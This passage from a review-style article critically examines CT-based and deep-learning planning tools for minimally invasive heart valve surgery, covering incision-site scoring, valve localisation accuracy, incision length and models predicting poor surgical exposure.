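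Whether an error of 4.7 mm is too large depends on how the system uses the junction. If neighbouring ribs are 22 mm apart, the junction is equally likely to lie at any height relative to them, and the error is entirely vertical, an error of 1.4 mm would change which rib space appears nearest in about 6% of patients, and an error of 4.7 mm would do so in about 21%. The junction in those patients lies almost midway between two spaces, so either space would be acceptable if distance is all that matters.

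The same error matters more if the system also uses the junction to work out which way the aorta points, for example by drawing a line from the valve to the junction. If the two points are 20 mm apart and one is 4.7 mm too far to the side, the line tilts by 13°.

### Adding the angle of view

Incisions at the same distance from a valve can give the surgeon different views of it. Seen straight on, the valve's ring looks roughly circular, but from an angle it looks like an ellipse. Its apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, to 91% at 25° from the perpendicular, 71% at 45° and 50% at 60°. Most later systems therefore measure the angle as well as the distance.

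Elattar, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *A computed tomography-based planning tool for predicting difficulty of minimally invasive aortic*, examined whether the access angle matters in practice. This is the angle between the axis of the aorta's base and the line from the incision to the valve. Their prototype measured it and drew angles and distances as contour lines on a model of the rib cage. In 14 patients who received a new aortic valve through a mini-sternotomy, larger angles went with longer cross-clamp times (correlation 0.60) and higher scores for difficulty of access (0.57). Distance had no significant association with any outcome. If that holds generally, the nearest-space rule optimises the less important measurement.

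The sample was only 14 patients, however, so the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.60 is wide, from about 0.10 to 0.86. When the researchers extended the series to 100 patients, they no longer found an association between access angle and operating time. They suggest that the surgeons had become more skilled and so depended less on the anatomy, or it may be that the first result was due to chance.

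A planning system is supposed to make the operation easier for a given patient by moving the incision. Neither series tested this directly. All the patients had a mini-sternotomy, so both series compared patients with awkward anatomy to patients with convenient anatomy.

*Patient-specific access planning in minimally invasive mitral valve surgery* (Di Perna, Castro and colleagues, 2020) used both angle and distance to compare incision sites on the CT scans of 14 patients. An expert marked the valve's ring by hand, or the software extracted it if the patient had received contrast. The software then calculated the valve plane and compared the intercostal spaces by how near they were to it and how close to perpendicular the view would be. It showed the angles for the fourth, fifth and sixth spaces on a chart, and the distance from skin to valve as a colour map. The chart let a surgeon see whether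 the fifth space was much better than the fourth or only slightly better, which a recommendation alone would not show. The team hypothesised that the method would benefit patients and called for a clinical evaluation to test this.

### Choosing a route to the aortic valve

In aortic surgery the system may also have to choose between splitting part of the breastbone and going between the ribs. *Automatic Planning And Simulation For Minimally Invasive Aortic Valve Surgery* (Ruggieri, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that based this choice on where the ascending aorta lies relative to the centreline and right edge of the breastbone. The tool then used the valve's position to select an intercostal space, and warned the surgeon if the aorta was unusually deep or the valve very low.

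The team ran the tool on scans from 50 patients. Two surgeons checked the results, and both judged the detection perfect for 93% of the intercostal spaces, 96% of the breastbone edges and 93% of the centrelines. However, they were reviewing the software's output, and people readily accept a plausible line already on the screen. The figures would probably have been lower if the surgeons had marked the scans themselves before seeing the software's version.

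In *Decision support system for the planning of minimally invasive aortic valve replacement*, Li, Castro and colleagues (2018) compared their system's detections and measurements with an expert's manual choices. They report that the system proposed the correct surgical strategy for 26 of 30 patients (87%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. In the other four cases, the user could adjust the anatomical features by hand, but this only helps if the user notices that something is wrong. Unlike the researchers, a surgeon who relies on the system in daily practice has no expert's answer to compare with.

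Capellini, Positano and colleagues (2022), in *A Decision-Support Informatics Platform for Minimally Invasive Aortic Valve Replacement*, describe RT-PLAN, which checks whether a patient qualifies for a right anterior mini-thoracotomy. It contains no machine learning. A person traces parts of the ribs and breastbone, and the software builds the model and measures it, which takes about 20 minutes in all. The patient has to meet three criteria:

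| Criterion | Patients who met it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| More than half of the ascending aorta lies to the right of the breastbone's right edge | 10 |
| The aorta is less than 10 cm from the breastbone | 24 |
| The aorta leans at least 45° from the body's long axis | 14 |
| All three | 6 |

A surgeon who measured the same scans by hand selected the same six patients, and the average angles from the two methods differed by only 0.4°. So RT-PLAN applies the criteria about as well as a surgeon does. Capellini and colleagues did not examine whether the criteria identify the patients who do well, and they propose a prospective study of surgical outcomes. A sharp cut-off treats an aorta at 44° differently from one at 46°, although the operation would hardly differ. But a cut-off does let the software reject a route altogether, as it did for 19 of the 25 patients.

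### Visibility scores

A distance and an angle describe a straight line to the target, but not whether anything blocks it. Ray casting, a technique from computer graphics, can estimate how much of the target is visible from the incision. The program places a viewpoint at the incision and sends straight lines to many points on the target. The visibility score is the percentage of lines that reach the target without hitting something else in the model.

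Omnicuris, a medical education website, summarises a ray-casting planner that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 for operations on children through a vertical cut below the right armpit. The planner scores each intercostal space for its view of the heart defect and of the places where the surgeon connects the heart-lung machine. One patient had a hole between the ventricles and an open duct between the aorta and the artery to the lungs. Moving the simulated incision from the usual fourth space to the third raised the visibility of the duct from 72% to 86% without worsening the view of the hole.

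This approach suits operations with several targets, because the nearest space for one may give a poor view of another. But its results depend heavily on what the model contains. The scan shows an inflated lung and a full heart, while during surgery the lung may be deflated and the surgeon holds tissue aside. A line of sight that the lung blocks in the model may therefore be clear in practice. The summary describes simulated visibility in one patient and does not compare it with what a surgeon saw.

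### How the Rennes system finds the mitral valve

The Rennes group followed Di Perna's work with the system described in *Pre-operative planning of minimally invasive mitral valve surgery using deep-learning*. Evangelista and colleagues (2026) believe it is the first to apply deep learning to CT scans for planning this operation.

The researchers trained an nnU-Net to label the heart's chambers and large vessels, the ribs and the breastbone. They used 317 heart-related scans from the public TotalSegmentator collection, with 201 for training, 50 for validation and 66 for testing. The average Dice score on the test scans was about 94%, and the third to sixth ribs scored between 95% and 96%. The researchers give no Dice scores for their own hospital's patients, on whom the rest of the study depends.

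The network does not label the mitral valve, so the system needs another step to find it. The team compared three ways to do this on contrast CT scans from 28 patients who had already undergone small-incision mitral surgery at the university hospital in Rennes.

In the manual method, which was the reference standard, an experienced surgeon marked points around the valve's opening, and the software calculated their centre and fitted a plane through them.

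The ring-shaped method uses only the labelled chambers. The software expands the left atrium and left ventricle until they overlap and takes the middle of the overlap as the valve's centre. It then draws a line from the centre of the atrium to the centre of the ventricle and places a ring across it, always 30 mm wide and 8 mm thick. The method needs no extra training, but if disease has enlarged the atrium more on one side, the atrium's centre moves and the ring tilts. The method also treats the ring as flat, although a real mitral ring is shaped like a saddle.

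The third method uses an attention U-Net, a U-Net with added components that give more weight to the relevant parts of the image. It processes two-dimensional slices around the valve, finds the points where the valve's leaflets attach, and joins them into a ring. The paper doesn't state which scans the team used to train this network. If the training scans included any of the 28 test patients, the measured errors would be too low.

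*DeepValve* tested three neural networks for finding the mitral valve on 120 heart MRI images from patients with mitral valve disease. The best landmark model located its points accurately. DeepValve detects the valve but does not recommend an incision.

### Measured accuracy

The Rennes team compared each automatic method with the surgeon's markings. The figures are averages, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

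| Difference from the surgeon's markings | Ring-shaped | Attention U-Net | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the valve plane | 16.3° ± 11.5° | 11.5° ± 9.4° | 0.1 |
| Distance from the landmarks | 5.5 ± 2.7 mm | 3.1 ± 1.3 mm | below 0.01 |

Evangelista and colleagues conclude that the attention U-Net outperformed the ring-shaped method on both measures, but only the difference in distance was statistically significant. For the angle, the P value was 0.1, so if the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval implied by this P value runs from roughly 1° worse to 11° better. The attention U-Net may well be better at finding the valve's tilt, but 28 patients were too few to confirm it.

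Part of the improvement in distance may also be irrelevant to the incision, because the width of the valve's ring isn't used to choose where to cut. A leaking mitral valve often has a stretched ring. If a patient's ring is 40 mm wide, the surgeon's landmarks lie about 5 mm outside a 30 mm model, even if the model has the right centre and tilt. The attention U-Net can fit the real width, so it would get a better distance score.

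The abstract cites an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.206 as evidence of better performance. This coefficient measures how well two sets of measurements agree, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it compares the two automatic methods with each other, so a low value shows only that their results differed. Either method could be better, or both could be poor. Showing which is better requires comparing each with the reference standard, as the table does.

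Disagreement between the methods could still be useful. If their estimates of the valve plane's angle differ widely in the same patient, at least one is wrong, and the system could flag the case for a person to check.

The reference standard also has a weakness, because one surgeon marked all 28 valves. The team considers the variation between surgeons likely to be negligible for its purpose, but did not measure it. An average error of 11.5° would be close to human performance if a second surgeon's planes typically differed from the first's by 10°, but much worse than human performance if they differed by 2°. The 2017 aortic study had a second observer, so it could make this comparison.

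The paper does not report the maximum angular error, but it must have been at least about 19°, because the 28 errors averaged 11.5° with a standard deviation of 9.4° and none can be negative. The true maximum was probably higher.

### How a tilt in the valve plane moves the incision

An error in the valve's position and an error in its tilt affect the incision very differently. If the software puts the whole valve 3 mm too far to one side, the ideal line of sight also moves by 3 mm, however deep the valve is. If it gets the tilt wrong, the line swings around the valve like the hand of a clock, and the far end moves most. For a line that meets the skin squarely,

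shift at the skin = depth × tan(angular error)

At a depth of 120 mm, the average error of 11.5° moves the line by about 24 mm.

| Depth of the valve | Shift with an 11.5° error | Shift with a 16.3° error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 mm | 16 mm | 23 mm |
| 120 mm | 24 mm | 35 mm |
| 160 mm | 33 mm | 47 mm |
| 200 mm | 41 mm | 58 mm |

With ribs about 22 mm apart, a 24 mm shift straight up or down moves the line into the neighbouring intercostal space. A shift towards the front or back of the body mostly moves the line along the same space, so the space's number stays the same. If all directions are equally likely, the up-or-down part of a 24 mm shift averages about 16 mm, which is still most of the way to the next space.

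Small position errors can cause tilts this large because the valve is small. If the software places one edge of a 30 mm wide ring 3.1 mm too high and the opposite edge 3.1 mm too low, the plane tilts by nearly 12°. The study's average errors in distance and angle are therefore consistent with each other, and a system can locate the valve to within a few millimetres and still select the wrong space between the ribs.

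Evangelista and colleagues expect their tool to help most in patients who are obese or have a deformed chest, in women whose incision has to lie beneath the breast, and when the surgeon is still learning. But in obese patients the valve usually lies further from the skin, so the same angular error moves the recommended site further.

A site one space away from the ideal may still give a good view. Viewed from 11.5° off the perpendicular, the valve's ring appears at 98% of its full width. The loss is larger if the best available angle was already poor. At 40° the ring appears at 77% of its width, and a further 11.5° reduces that to 62%. This calculation ignores the room surgeons need for their instruments. Determining how much error they can tolerate requires measurements during operations, and the Rennes study made none.

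### Scoring the candidate sites

After locating the valve with the attention U-Net, the system calculates the distance to the valve and the viewing angle for each point on the patient's skin. It excludes points where a rib or the breastbone is in the way. The team built two ways of combining these results.

In one, the surgeon uses sliders to set limits on the distance and the angle, and the system highlights the skin that satisfies both limits and avoids bone. In the other, it calculates a single score for each point:

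Score = ratio × distance + (1 − ratio) × angle

The best incision site is the one with the lowest score. Before using the formula, the system rescales the distance and the angle to run from 0 to 100 within each patient. For the distance, it subtracts the patient's shortest distance, divides by the difference between the longest and the shortest, and multiplies by 100. It rescales the angle in the same way. The surgeon uses a slider to set the ratio between 0 and 1. The higher the ratio, the more weight the score gives to a short distance relative to a good angle.

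In an invented patient, distances range from 80 to 200 mm and angles from 5° to 85°. Site A is closer to the valve, but site B has the better angle. The two ratios come from Evangelista and colleagues, who use them to illustrate the slider.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 mm | 130 mm |
| Distance after rescaling | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| Angle | 25° | 10° |
| Angle after rescaling | 25.0 | 6.3 |
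| Score at a ratio of 0.29 | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| Score at a ratio of 0.78 | 18.5 | 33.9 |

The system recommends site B at the lower ratio and site A at the higher one, with a tie at about 0.43. The anatomy is the same throughout, so the recommendation depends on a preference the surgeon sets by hand. The paper gives no evidence for any particular ratio. Two surgeons who set the slider differently could get different incisions from the same scan, which would undermine the team's aim of standardising planning. The system could reduce this problem by showing whether its recommendation stays the same across a reasonable range of ratios.

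Errors in the valve plane can also change which site scores higher. At a ratio of 0.29, site B leads by about 6 points. If the two sites lie on opposite sides of the ideal line of sight, a tilt towards A makes A's angle smaller and B's larger. A tilt of about 3.4°, less than a third of the average error in the study, would be enough to tie the scores if the patient's overall range of angles stayed the same.

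### Why every patient gets a best site

Rescaling within each patient makes the scores relative. The closest point on the skin always gets a rescaled distance of 0, whether it is 80 mm or 160 mm from the valve. Some point always has the lowest score, so the system always has a site to recommend.

A second patient might have a much deeper chest, with distances from 160 to 280 mm and angles from 35° at best to 75° at worst. A site 180 mm from the valve at an angle of 45° would score 16.7 for distance and 25.0 for angle. Site A in the first patient has the same scores, although this site is 80 mm further from the valve and its angle is 20° worse. From the scores alone, the surgeon could not tell that the second patient might be better off with a different operation.

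The amount of skin in the scan can also affect the result. With the ratio at 0.5 for the first patient, site A wins by 20.8 to 24.0. If a wider image includes skin on the far side of the chest, 260 mm from the valve, and the range of angles stays the same, the longest distance rises from 200 to 260 mm. The 30 mm between the two sites then counts for less, and site B wins by 17.0 to 18.1, although neither site has changed. Someone who adjusted the image width could unknowingly move the recommended incision, unless the system always compared the same region of skin.

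Fixed scales would solve both problems. If the scale ran from 80 mm to 200 mm for everybody, a poor site would get a poor score in any patient. The slider interface already uses absolute limits, and it highlights nothing if no skin satisfies them. An empty result is a useful warning, provided the limits come from evidence about which distances and angles are workable. The score would be safer if the system also displayed the actual distance and angle.

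### What the angle measures

The paper's text defines the angle as the one between the perpendicular to the valve plane and the perpendicular to the skin at the centre of the incision. The surgeon's line of sight runs from the incision to the valve, usually at a slant to the skin, so this definition does not match it.

Suppose an area of skin is flat, parallel to the valve plane and 120 mm away from it. A site directly over the valve has an angle of 0° under either definition. At a site 70 mm to the side, the skin faces the same way, so the written definition still gives 0° and a system that followed it would rate both views as perfect. At the second site, however, the surgeon would see the valve from 30° off the perpendicular.

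Elsewhere, Evangelista and colleagues refer to a viewing angle between the candidate site and the valve's perpendicular, so the software may calculate the right quantity and the definition may just be badly worded. Even so, anyone who rebuilt the system from the paper could get a different ranking from the same scans. The team could settle the question by publishing the code or a worked example.

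The score also leaves out the height of the diaphragm, which Heuts and colleagues check before they choose a space. The Rennes paper cites research that links a high diaphragm to poor exposure of the mitral valve. The distance and angle don't reflect diaphragm height, and excluding bone doesn't account for it because the diaphragm is muscle. Ray casting could treat the diaphragm as an obstacle if the software had segmented it.

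### Comparing the recommendation with the operation

The Rennes team describes its system as preliminary and pre-clinical, and calls distance, angle and the absence of ribs surrogate (indirect) markers of exposure. The main limitations it lists are the small number of scans, the difficulty of locating the valve precisely and the reliance on one surgeon. The system did worse on scans with severe artefacts or rare anatomy. The team says scans timed to the heartbeat might improve the results.

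Another stated limitation is that some patients were scanned with their arms above their heads and others with their arms down. Raising the arms shifts the skin over the ribs, and because the system marks its recommended incision site on the skin, the mark can shift too.

The most important gap is that the team did not compare the recommended sites with operative results. All 28 patients had already had surgery, so the hospital's records probably show which intercostal space the surgeon used, and may show whether the surgeon had to lengthen the cut. With those records, the team could have checked how often the system agreed with the surgeon and whether operations went worse when they disagreed. Agreement alone would not prove that a site was good, because the surgeon may have chosen badly too. The team plans to evaluate its scoring methods in a series of clinical cases, and then to test whether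 the tool improves exposure or shortens the cross-clamp time.

*Desktop 3D printed anatomic models for minimally invasive direct coronary artery bypass* reports a comparison of this kind for coronary surgery, using printed models instead of planning software. Before each operation, a surgeon and an imaging specialist studied a printed model of the patient's chest and chose the best intercostal space, considering the angle of approach to the coronary artery and how to avoid having to lengthen the cut. The researchers then compared that choice with the best space according to the findings in the operating room. The same procedure would work for a planning system if someone recorded its recommendation before the surgeon made the first cut.

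## Choosing the incision size, and deciding whether a small incision is suitable

A recommended incision site does not establish how long the cut should be or whether a small incision is suitable for that patient. No published planning system appears to output an incision length. The Rennes prototype in *Pre-operative planning of minimally invasive mitral valve surgery using deep-learning* only marks a site on the skin. RT-PLAN assesses whether patients are suitable for one route to the aortic valve but does not size the incision. For now, the evidence on incision length and suitability comes mostly from surgeons' own measurements and operating records.

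### Skin, ribs and total length

"Incision length" can mean the length of the cut in the skin, the length of the opening between the ribs, or the total length of every cut on the body. The surgeon cuts along the space between two ribs, so a longer cut makes the opening longer but not wider. One surgical team assessed 79 patients for endoscopic mitral repair and found that the gap between the ribs at the entry site was typically 7 to 26 mm. A 40 mm cut would give a patient with a 26 mm gap an opening with almost four times the area of one in a patient with a 7 mm gap, unless the surgeon forced the ribs apart, which causes more pain afterwards.

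Body fat mainly affects the cut in the skin. If the instruments pivot between the ribs and have to swing 20° to either side, the opening at the skin must be longer than the opening at the ribs by 2 × thickness × tan 20°, where thickness is the distance from skin to ribs. That adds 16 mm if the tissue is 22 mm thick and 46 mm if it is 63 mm thick. *Small cuts, big questions*, a series of robotic heart operations in Pittsburgh, reports these thicknesses for two women. The thinner woman's main cut was 7 cm long and the heavier woman's was 9 cm. The 2 cm difference is smaller than the 3 cm the geometry predicts, perhaps because a retractor can push fat aside.

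The same series shows how much the smaller cuts add to the total incision length. The figures are medians in centimetres, and the last column includes the cuts for connecting the heart-lung machine.

| Robotic operation | Patients | Main cut between the ribs | All chest cuts | All cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitral repair | 112 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Coronary bypass through a small cut | 29 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
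| Coronary bypass through ports only | 63 | None | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Software that minimised only the working port could favour a plan with more holes elsewhere. A planner should state which length it is recommending.

### What predicts the length

The Pittsburgh surgeon operated on 218 patients, and the analysis covers the 204 who had one of the three common operations. The team measured every cut with a sterile ruler at the end of each operation. The median total length was 16.5 cm, and the range was 10 to 62 cm.

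When the team analysed the possible causes together, five remained associated with a longer total length: a higher body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), the type of operation, conversion, technical problems and a longer operation. Only the first two are known before surgery. BMI was only weakly correlated with total length, at 0.25 across the series (accounting for about 6% of the variation) and 0.39 among the mitral patients (about 15%).

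Total incision length is associated with conversion partly by definition, because the total includes the sternotomy. The median total was 35 cm in converted patients, and no patient who avoided conversion had a total above 30 cm. In operations with technical problems, the median was only 1 cm longer than in those without. It is unclear how common these problems were, because the article gives a figure of 41% of operations in its text and 59% in its table.

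### Why past lengths make poor training data

A developer could train a network to predict these final lengths from CT scans, but the lengths include any enlargement made after the planned cut. If a port bled and the surgeon enlarged it, the extra centimetre would enter the training data as though the patient's anatomy had required it. The Pittsburgh team lists bleeding as one reason that ports for 8 mm robotic instruments ended up 1 to 3 cm long. Excluding the converted patients would remove the most extreme values but not these smaller extensions.

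The network would also learn the surgeon's habits. If a surgeon makes a 7 cm cut in nearly every mitral patient, the records show that 7 cm was enough, but not which patients could have had a 5 cm cut. A network trained on one surgeon's cases could predict that surgeon's next cut accurately and still give poor advice to other surgeons.

The Pittsburgh team suggests comparing the length marked before the operation with the final length. This comparison would make much better training data, particularly if the surgeon also noted why any extension was necessary. An extension for poor exposure shows that the first cut was too short, but an extension for bleeding is little evidence about the plan. The same record would help interpret the team's finding that longer incisions were associated with more blood transfusions and longer hospital stays. The team infers that smaller cuts might reduce complications,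 but a difficult operation can cause both the longer cut and the transfusion.

### How instruments and technique set the size

Between January 2022 and June 2024, one surgeon repaired congenital heart defects in 1,513 patients through a vertical cut of 2–5 cm below the right armpit. None needed conversion. The surgeon connected the heart-lung machine through the same opening, so these patients had no groin incisions.

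The patients' median age was 1.1 years and their median weight was 9 kg; only 66 weighed 50 kg or more. A 3 cm cut is large relative to a baby's chest, so the absence of conversions is weak evidence about adults. The surgeon also still preferred a sternotomy for some complex defects.

Even so, the series shows that equipment can change whether this route is suitable for a patient. Surgeons once considered it unsuitable for patients above 30 kg. This surgeon used longer, thinner instruments, a clamp that took up less of the opening, and, in larger patients, a camera through an extra 5 mm hole. The heaviest patient weighed 101.6 kg. Software trained on the earlier practice would have rejected that patient because of a limit set by the older equipment.

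Incisions for aortic valve surgery through the front of the right chest have also become shorter, from about 10 cm in the first series in 1998 to about 5 cm now, according to *Not All SAVR Are Created Equal*, a review of routes to the aortic valve. Developers should therefore specify the instruments and technique on which a recommended length depends, and retest the recommendation when either changes.

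### Predicting a poor view of the mitral valve

Deciding whether a small incision is suitable means predicting from the scan how likely the surgeon is to struggle to see or reach the target. In *Prediction of poor exposure in endoscopic mitral valve surgery using computed tomography*, Jung, van Kuijk and colleagues (2024) reviewed operative videos from 263 patients in Maastricht and graded the view of the valve from 0 (excellent) to 3 (very poor). Grade 2 meant that the atrial wall hid or deformed the valve's ring enough to interfere significantly with surgery. At grade 3, the ring was so squeezed that its full shape was impossible to make out.

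Exposure was poor in 46 patients and very poor in 14, a total of 23%, even though the surgeons had used a three-dimensional CT reconstruction to choose the best incision site for every patient. A well-chosen site evidently does not guarantee a good view. Jung and colleagues think that once the heart is empty, the diaphragm rises and pushes it upwards, so the atrial wall collapses into the field of view. Moving the incision would not necessarily prevent this.

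Their model uses BMI and four CT measurements:

log-odds = −5.993 + 0.248 × BMI + 0.013 × chest width − 0.072 × heart angle − 0.027 × heart width + 0.030 × diaphragm difference

probability of poor exposure = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The heart angle, in degrees, is the angle between the left ventricle's long axis and the horizontal. The diaphragm difference, in millimetres, is how far the top of the right half of the diaphragm rises above the diaphragm's level in the midline. The two widths are also in millimetres.

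The formula gives a risk of about 9% for a patient with the typical measurements of the group with good or fair exposure, including a BMI of 24.7. For a patient with the typical measurements of the group with poor exposure, including a BMI of 28.5, it gives about 37%, which is still below one half.

Jung and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.822. This is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with poor exposure than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The measure depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model that predicted double every patient's true risk could still get the same score.

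The team used bootstrapping to estimate how much testing the model on its own training patients had inflated its performance. They repeatedly drew new samples from the same group, refitted the model and compared the results. This lowered the expected figure for future patients to 0.797. All the samples came from Maastricht, so the correction can't account for differences in another hospital's patients, scans or technique. A single surgeon graded all the videos, after agreeing on the grading with a colleague using 50 of them.

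### What a cut-off would mean for patients

A planner needs a cut-off to turn a predicted risk into a yes or no. Jung and colleagues propose none, but their corrected area under the curve gives an idea of the trade-off. The table applies three possible cut-offs to 1,000 patients, of whom 228 would have poor exposure, as in Maastricht. It assumes that the risk scores of patients with and without poor exposure follow bell curves of equal spread.

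| Share of poor-exposure patients flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Needlessly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 114 | 114 | 93 |
| 80% | 182 | 46 | 285 |
| 90% | 205 | 23 | 419 |

If flagged patients went straight to sternotomy, 467 of the 1,000 would have one under the middle cut-off, including 285 who would have had an adequate view through a small incision. The stricter cut-off would spare 23 more patients a poor view but lead to 134 more unnecessary sternotomies.

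Even a correctly flagged patient might have done well with the small incision. The Maastricht surgeons converted only two of the 263 patients because of a poor view. Among patients who had a mitral repair, 34% of those with poor or very poor exposure had an adverse outcome, such as a narrowed valve or a second operation, compared with 22% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.057).

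Of the 14 patients with very poor exposure, nine had an adverse outcome and three needed another operation on the valve, compared with 48 and 11 of the other 217. Screening for this group would make more sense, but it was too small for a model with several predictors. The best single measurement was the diaphragm difference, with an area under the curve of 0.826. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cut-off that flagged 80% of these patients would correctly flag about 42 in every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag nearly 300.

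### Shallow and deep chests

Surgeons often worry about shallow chests, which leave little room for instruments. In *Anteroposterior Diameter Is Associated with Conversion from Right Minithoracotomy to Median Sternotomy*, the median distance from breastbone to spine was 100 mm in the four patients converted to sternotomy and 124 mm in the other 250. The study proposes 100 mm as a threshold.

Four conversions are too few to support a chest-depth cutoff, and only one of them was for difficult exposure. The median chest depth among the converted patients was 100 mm, so at least two of the four measured about 100 mm or more, and a rule that excluded only shallower chests would not have excluded them. The surgeon had also begun avoiding chests shallower than 100 mm in July 2019, halfway through the study, leaving fewer patients to test the rule on. All four converted patients were women. Women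 tend to have shallower chests, so the rule would deny them a small incision more often than men.

*Effect of Narrow Chest on Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery* (Sawa, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial external check on the 100 mm rule. In this Japanese series of 206 patients, 53 had chests that were unusually shallow for their width. Their average chest depth was 89 mm, so most would have failed the rule. The surgeons converted one or two patients because of bleeding (the article is inconsistent about the number) and none because of poor exposure. They clamped the aorta for 13 minutes longer on average in the narrow-chested patients, but depth itself did not correlate with clamp time.

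This is evidence against treating 100 mm as a firm limit, but it is not conclusive. Sawa and colleagues measured depth at the lower end of the breastbone rather than at the level of the mitral valve, and the surgeons had already judged these patients suitable. None of the 53 patients had an exposure-related conversion, but the true rate of such conversions could still be as high as about 6%.

The association was reversed in Maastricht, where patients with poor exposure had deeper chests, averaging 140 mm in the midline at the level of the mitral valve, compared with 130 mm for the rest. Both findings may be right, because a shallow chest restricts the instruments, while patients with deep chests are often heavier, with a more distant valve and a higher diaphragm. If so, risk rises at both ends of the range, and a model with a single coefficient for depth will misestimate it at one end.

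The viewing angle, which the Rennes system uses to score sites, may also be less informative than it seems. In the group with measured rib gaps, 63 patients had endoscopic repair, and surgeons classed 21 of these operations as demanding because they had to work one-handed for part of the time. Demanding and easy operations did not differ significantly in the angle between the valve plane and the line from the working port, or in chest depth or gap width. The surgeons could improve an awkward angle by lifting the atrium with a retractor.

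A combined score did separate the two groups:

score = chest depth + 4 × gap width − distance from entry point to valve

The score averaged 53 in easy operations and 40 in demanding ones. But the surgeons chose the weights from experience and tested the score on the same patients, so it needs to be tested on new patients.

### Criteria for reaching the aortic valve through the right chest

For aortic valve surgery, many surgeons look at where the ascending aorta lies relative to the breastbone. The Van Praet classification divides this position into four classes. In class IA, the aorta lies entirely to the right of the breastbone, and in class IB, more than half of it does. In class II, more than half lies beneath the breastbone, and in class III, more than half lies to the left.

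*Eligibility for minithoracotomy aortic valve replacement* (Barthelemy, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) describes a French hospital whose policy was to offer the operation only to patients in classes IA and IB. None of its first 57 patients needed conversion, and the team concludes that the classification is enough to determine eligibility. The results suggest that the selected patients could safely have the operation. But the team mentions only one patient outside those two classes, so the results can't show that patients in class II or III are unsuitable.

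Barthelemy and colleagues also examined whether more detailed measurements predicted longer operations in 46 patients. Only the distance from skin to valve ring did, and its correlation with clamp time was weak (0.31). They found no association for the access angle that Elattar and colleagues had linked to difficulty. However, Elattar's proposed danger zone began at 38°, and only two of the French patients exceeded that angle. Although the study took place at another hospital, it could therefore barely test whether angles in that zone make operations harder.

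Published criteria differ considerably in what they measure and how many patients they exclude. The figures from *Minimally Invasive Aortic Valve Surgery* come from a 2026 review.

| Source | Limit on distance | Other main criteria | Patients who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-PLAN | Breastbone to aorta under 10 cm | More than half of the aorta to the right; lean of at least 45° | 6 of 25 |
| Barthelemy and colleagues | Skin to valve ring no more than 16 cm | More than half of the aorta to the right | Not reported |
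| *Minimally Invasive Aortic Valve Surgery* | Intercostal space to valve ring under 12–14 cm | Ascending aorta under 4.5 cm wide; right coronary artery more than 12 mm from the ring | 60–80% |

Measuring from the skin rather than the intercostal space can change whether a patient falls within the limit. In a patient with 6 cm of tissue over the ribs, a valve ring 11 cm from the intercostal space would be within the review's limit, but it would be about 17 cm from the skin and exceed the French limit.

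Some surgeons reject this kind of selection. Martella, Kernis and colleagues (2015), in *Right Thoracotomy Minimally Invasive AVR*, argue that measurements from aorta to breastbone do not reliably predict exposure and often exclude patients from small-incision surgery. They performed every isolated aortic valve operation through the right chest, and used the valve's position and orientation on CT to decide how close to the breastbone to cut. Hospitals that use a small incision for almost everyone can test an exclusion rule properly, because they also learn what happens to the patients it would have excluded.

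A model can also go wrong because of the outcome it is trained to predict. In *Aortic Valve Replacement*, Irace, Chirichilli and colleagues (2023) studied 246 patients who had a mini-sternotomy and found that large body size, a wide valve ring and heavy calcium deposits predicted longer operations. Calcium takes time to remove however good the view is. A model trained to predict operating time would therefore partly learn how diseased the valve was, and its predictions might weigh against a small incision for a patient whose valve was easy to reach.

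### When the planner should advise against a small incision

A system that always finds a best site needs a separate output, based on absolute measurements or a predicted risk, to indicate when no small incision is advisable.

The limit should depend on the harm each mistake does. Let H be the extra harm of attempting a small incision in a patient who turns out to have poor exposure, and L the harm of an unnecessary sternotomy. Advising against the small incision does less expected harm when the risk of poor exposure exceeds

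L / (L + H)

If a team considers the first mistake four times as harmful as the second, the limit is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If it considers them equally harmful, the limit is 50%. The typical poor-exposure patient in Maastricht had a predicted risk of 37%, so the team would advise against a small incision under the 20% limit but not under the 50% limit. Surgeons and patients should agree on this ratio before developers see how many people each limit would exclude. The ratio may reasonably differ between a beginner and an expert, because an expert can do more with a poor view.

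This method works only if a predicted risk of 20% means that about 20 in 100 such patients have poor exposure. In Maastricht, predictions agreed well with outcomes up to about 60% but were too high above that. At a hospital with a different retractor or a longer standard incision, they could be wrong at every risk level. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a review, finds that prediction models in heart surgery often come from one centre and lack adequate external validation. Jung's model also came from one centre and appears to have had no external validation, and the Japanese and French series are only partial checks on the other predictors. Until a hospital has compared predictions with its own results, it should use any of these limits to prompt a surgeon's review, not to exclude patients automatically.

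A limit also becomes harder to correct once a hospital adopts it. When every patient above the limit has a sternotomy, the hospital stops learning whether a small incision would have worked for them. A surgeon can reduce this problem by recording the prediction for every patient and continuing to offer small incisions to suitable patients just above the limit.

The planner also needs to be able to return "not enough information" as a result. Only 164 of the 263 Maastricht patients had every measurement required to build the model. For the others, the scan often did not cover enough of the chest or lacked a particular view. Filling the gaps with average values would make an unusual patient look more ordinary. A "not enough information" result should lead to another scan or a manual assessment.

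A warning also does not have to lead to sternotomy. The team that measured rib gaps in its 79 patients originally sent those with very shallow chests to open surgery, but later began operating on such patients through a skin cut 1–2 cm longer, with the working port further to the side.

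## Carrying the plan from the scan to the patient on the table

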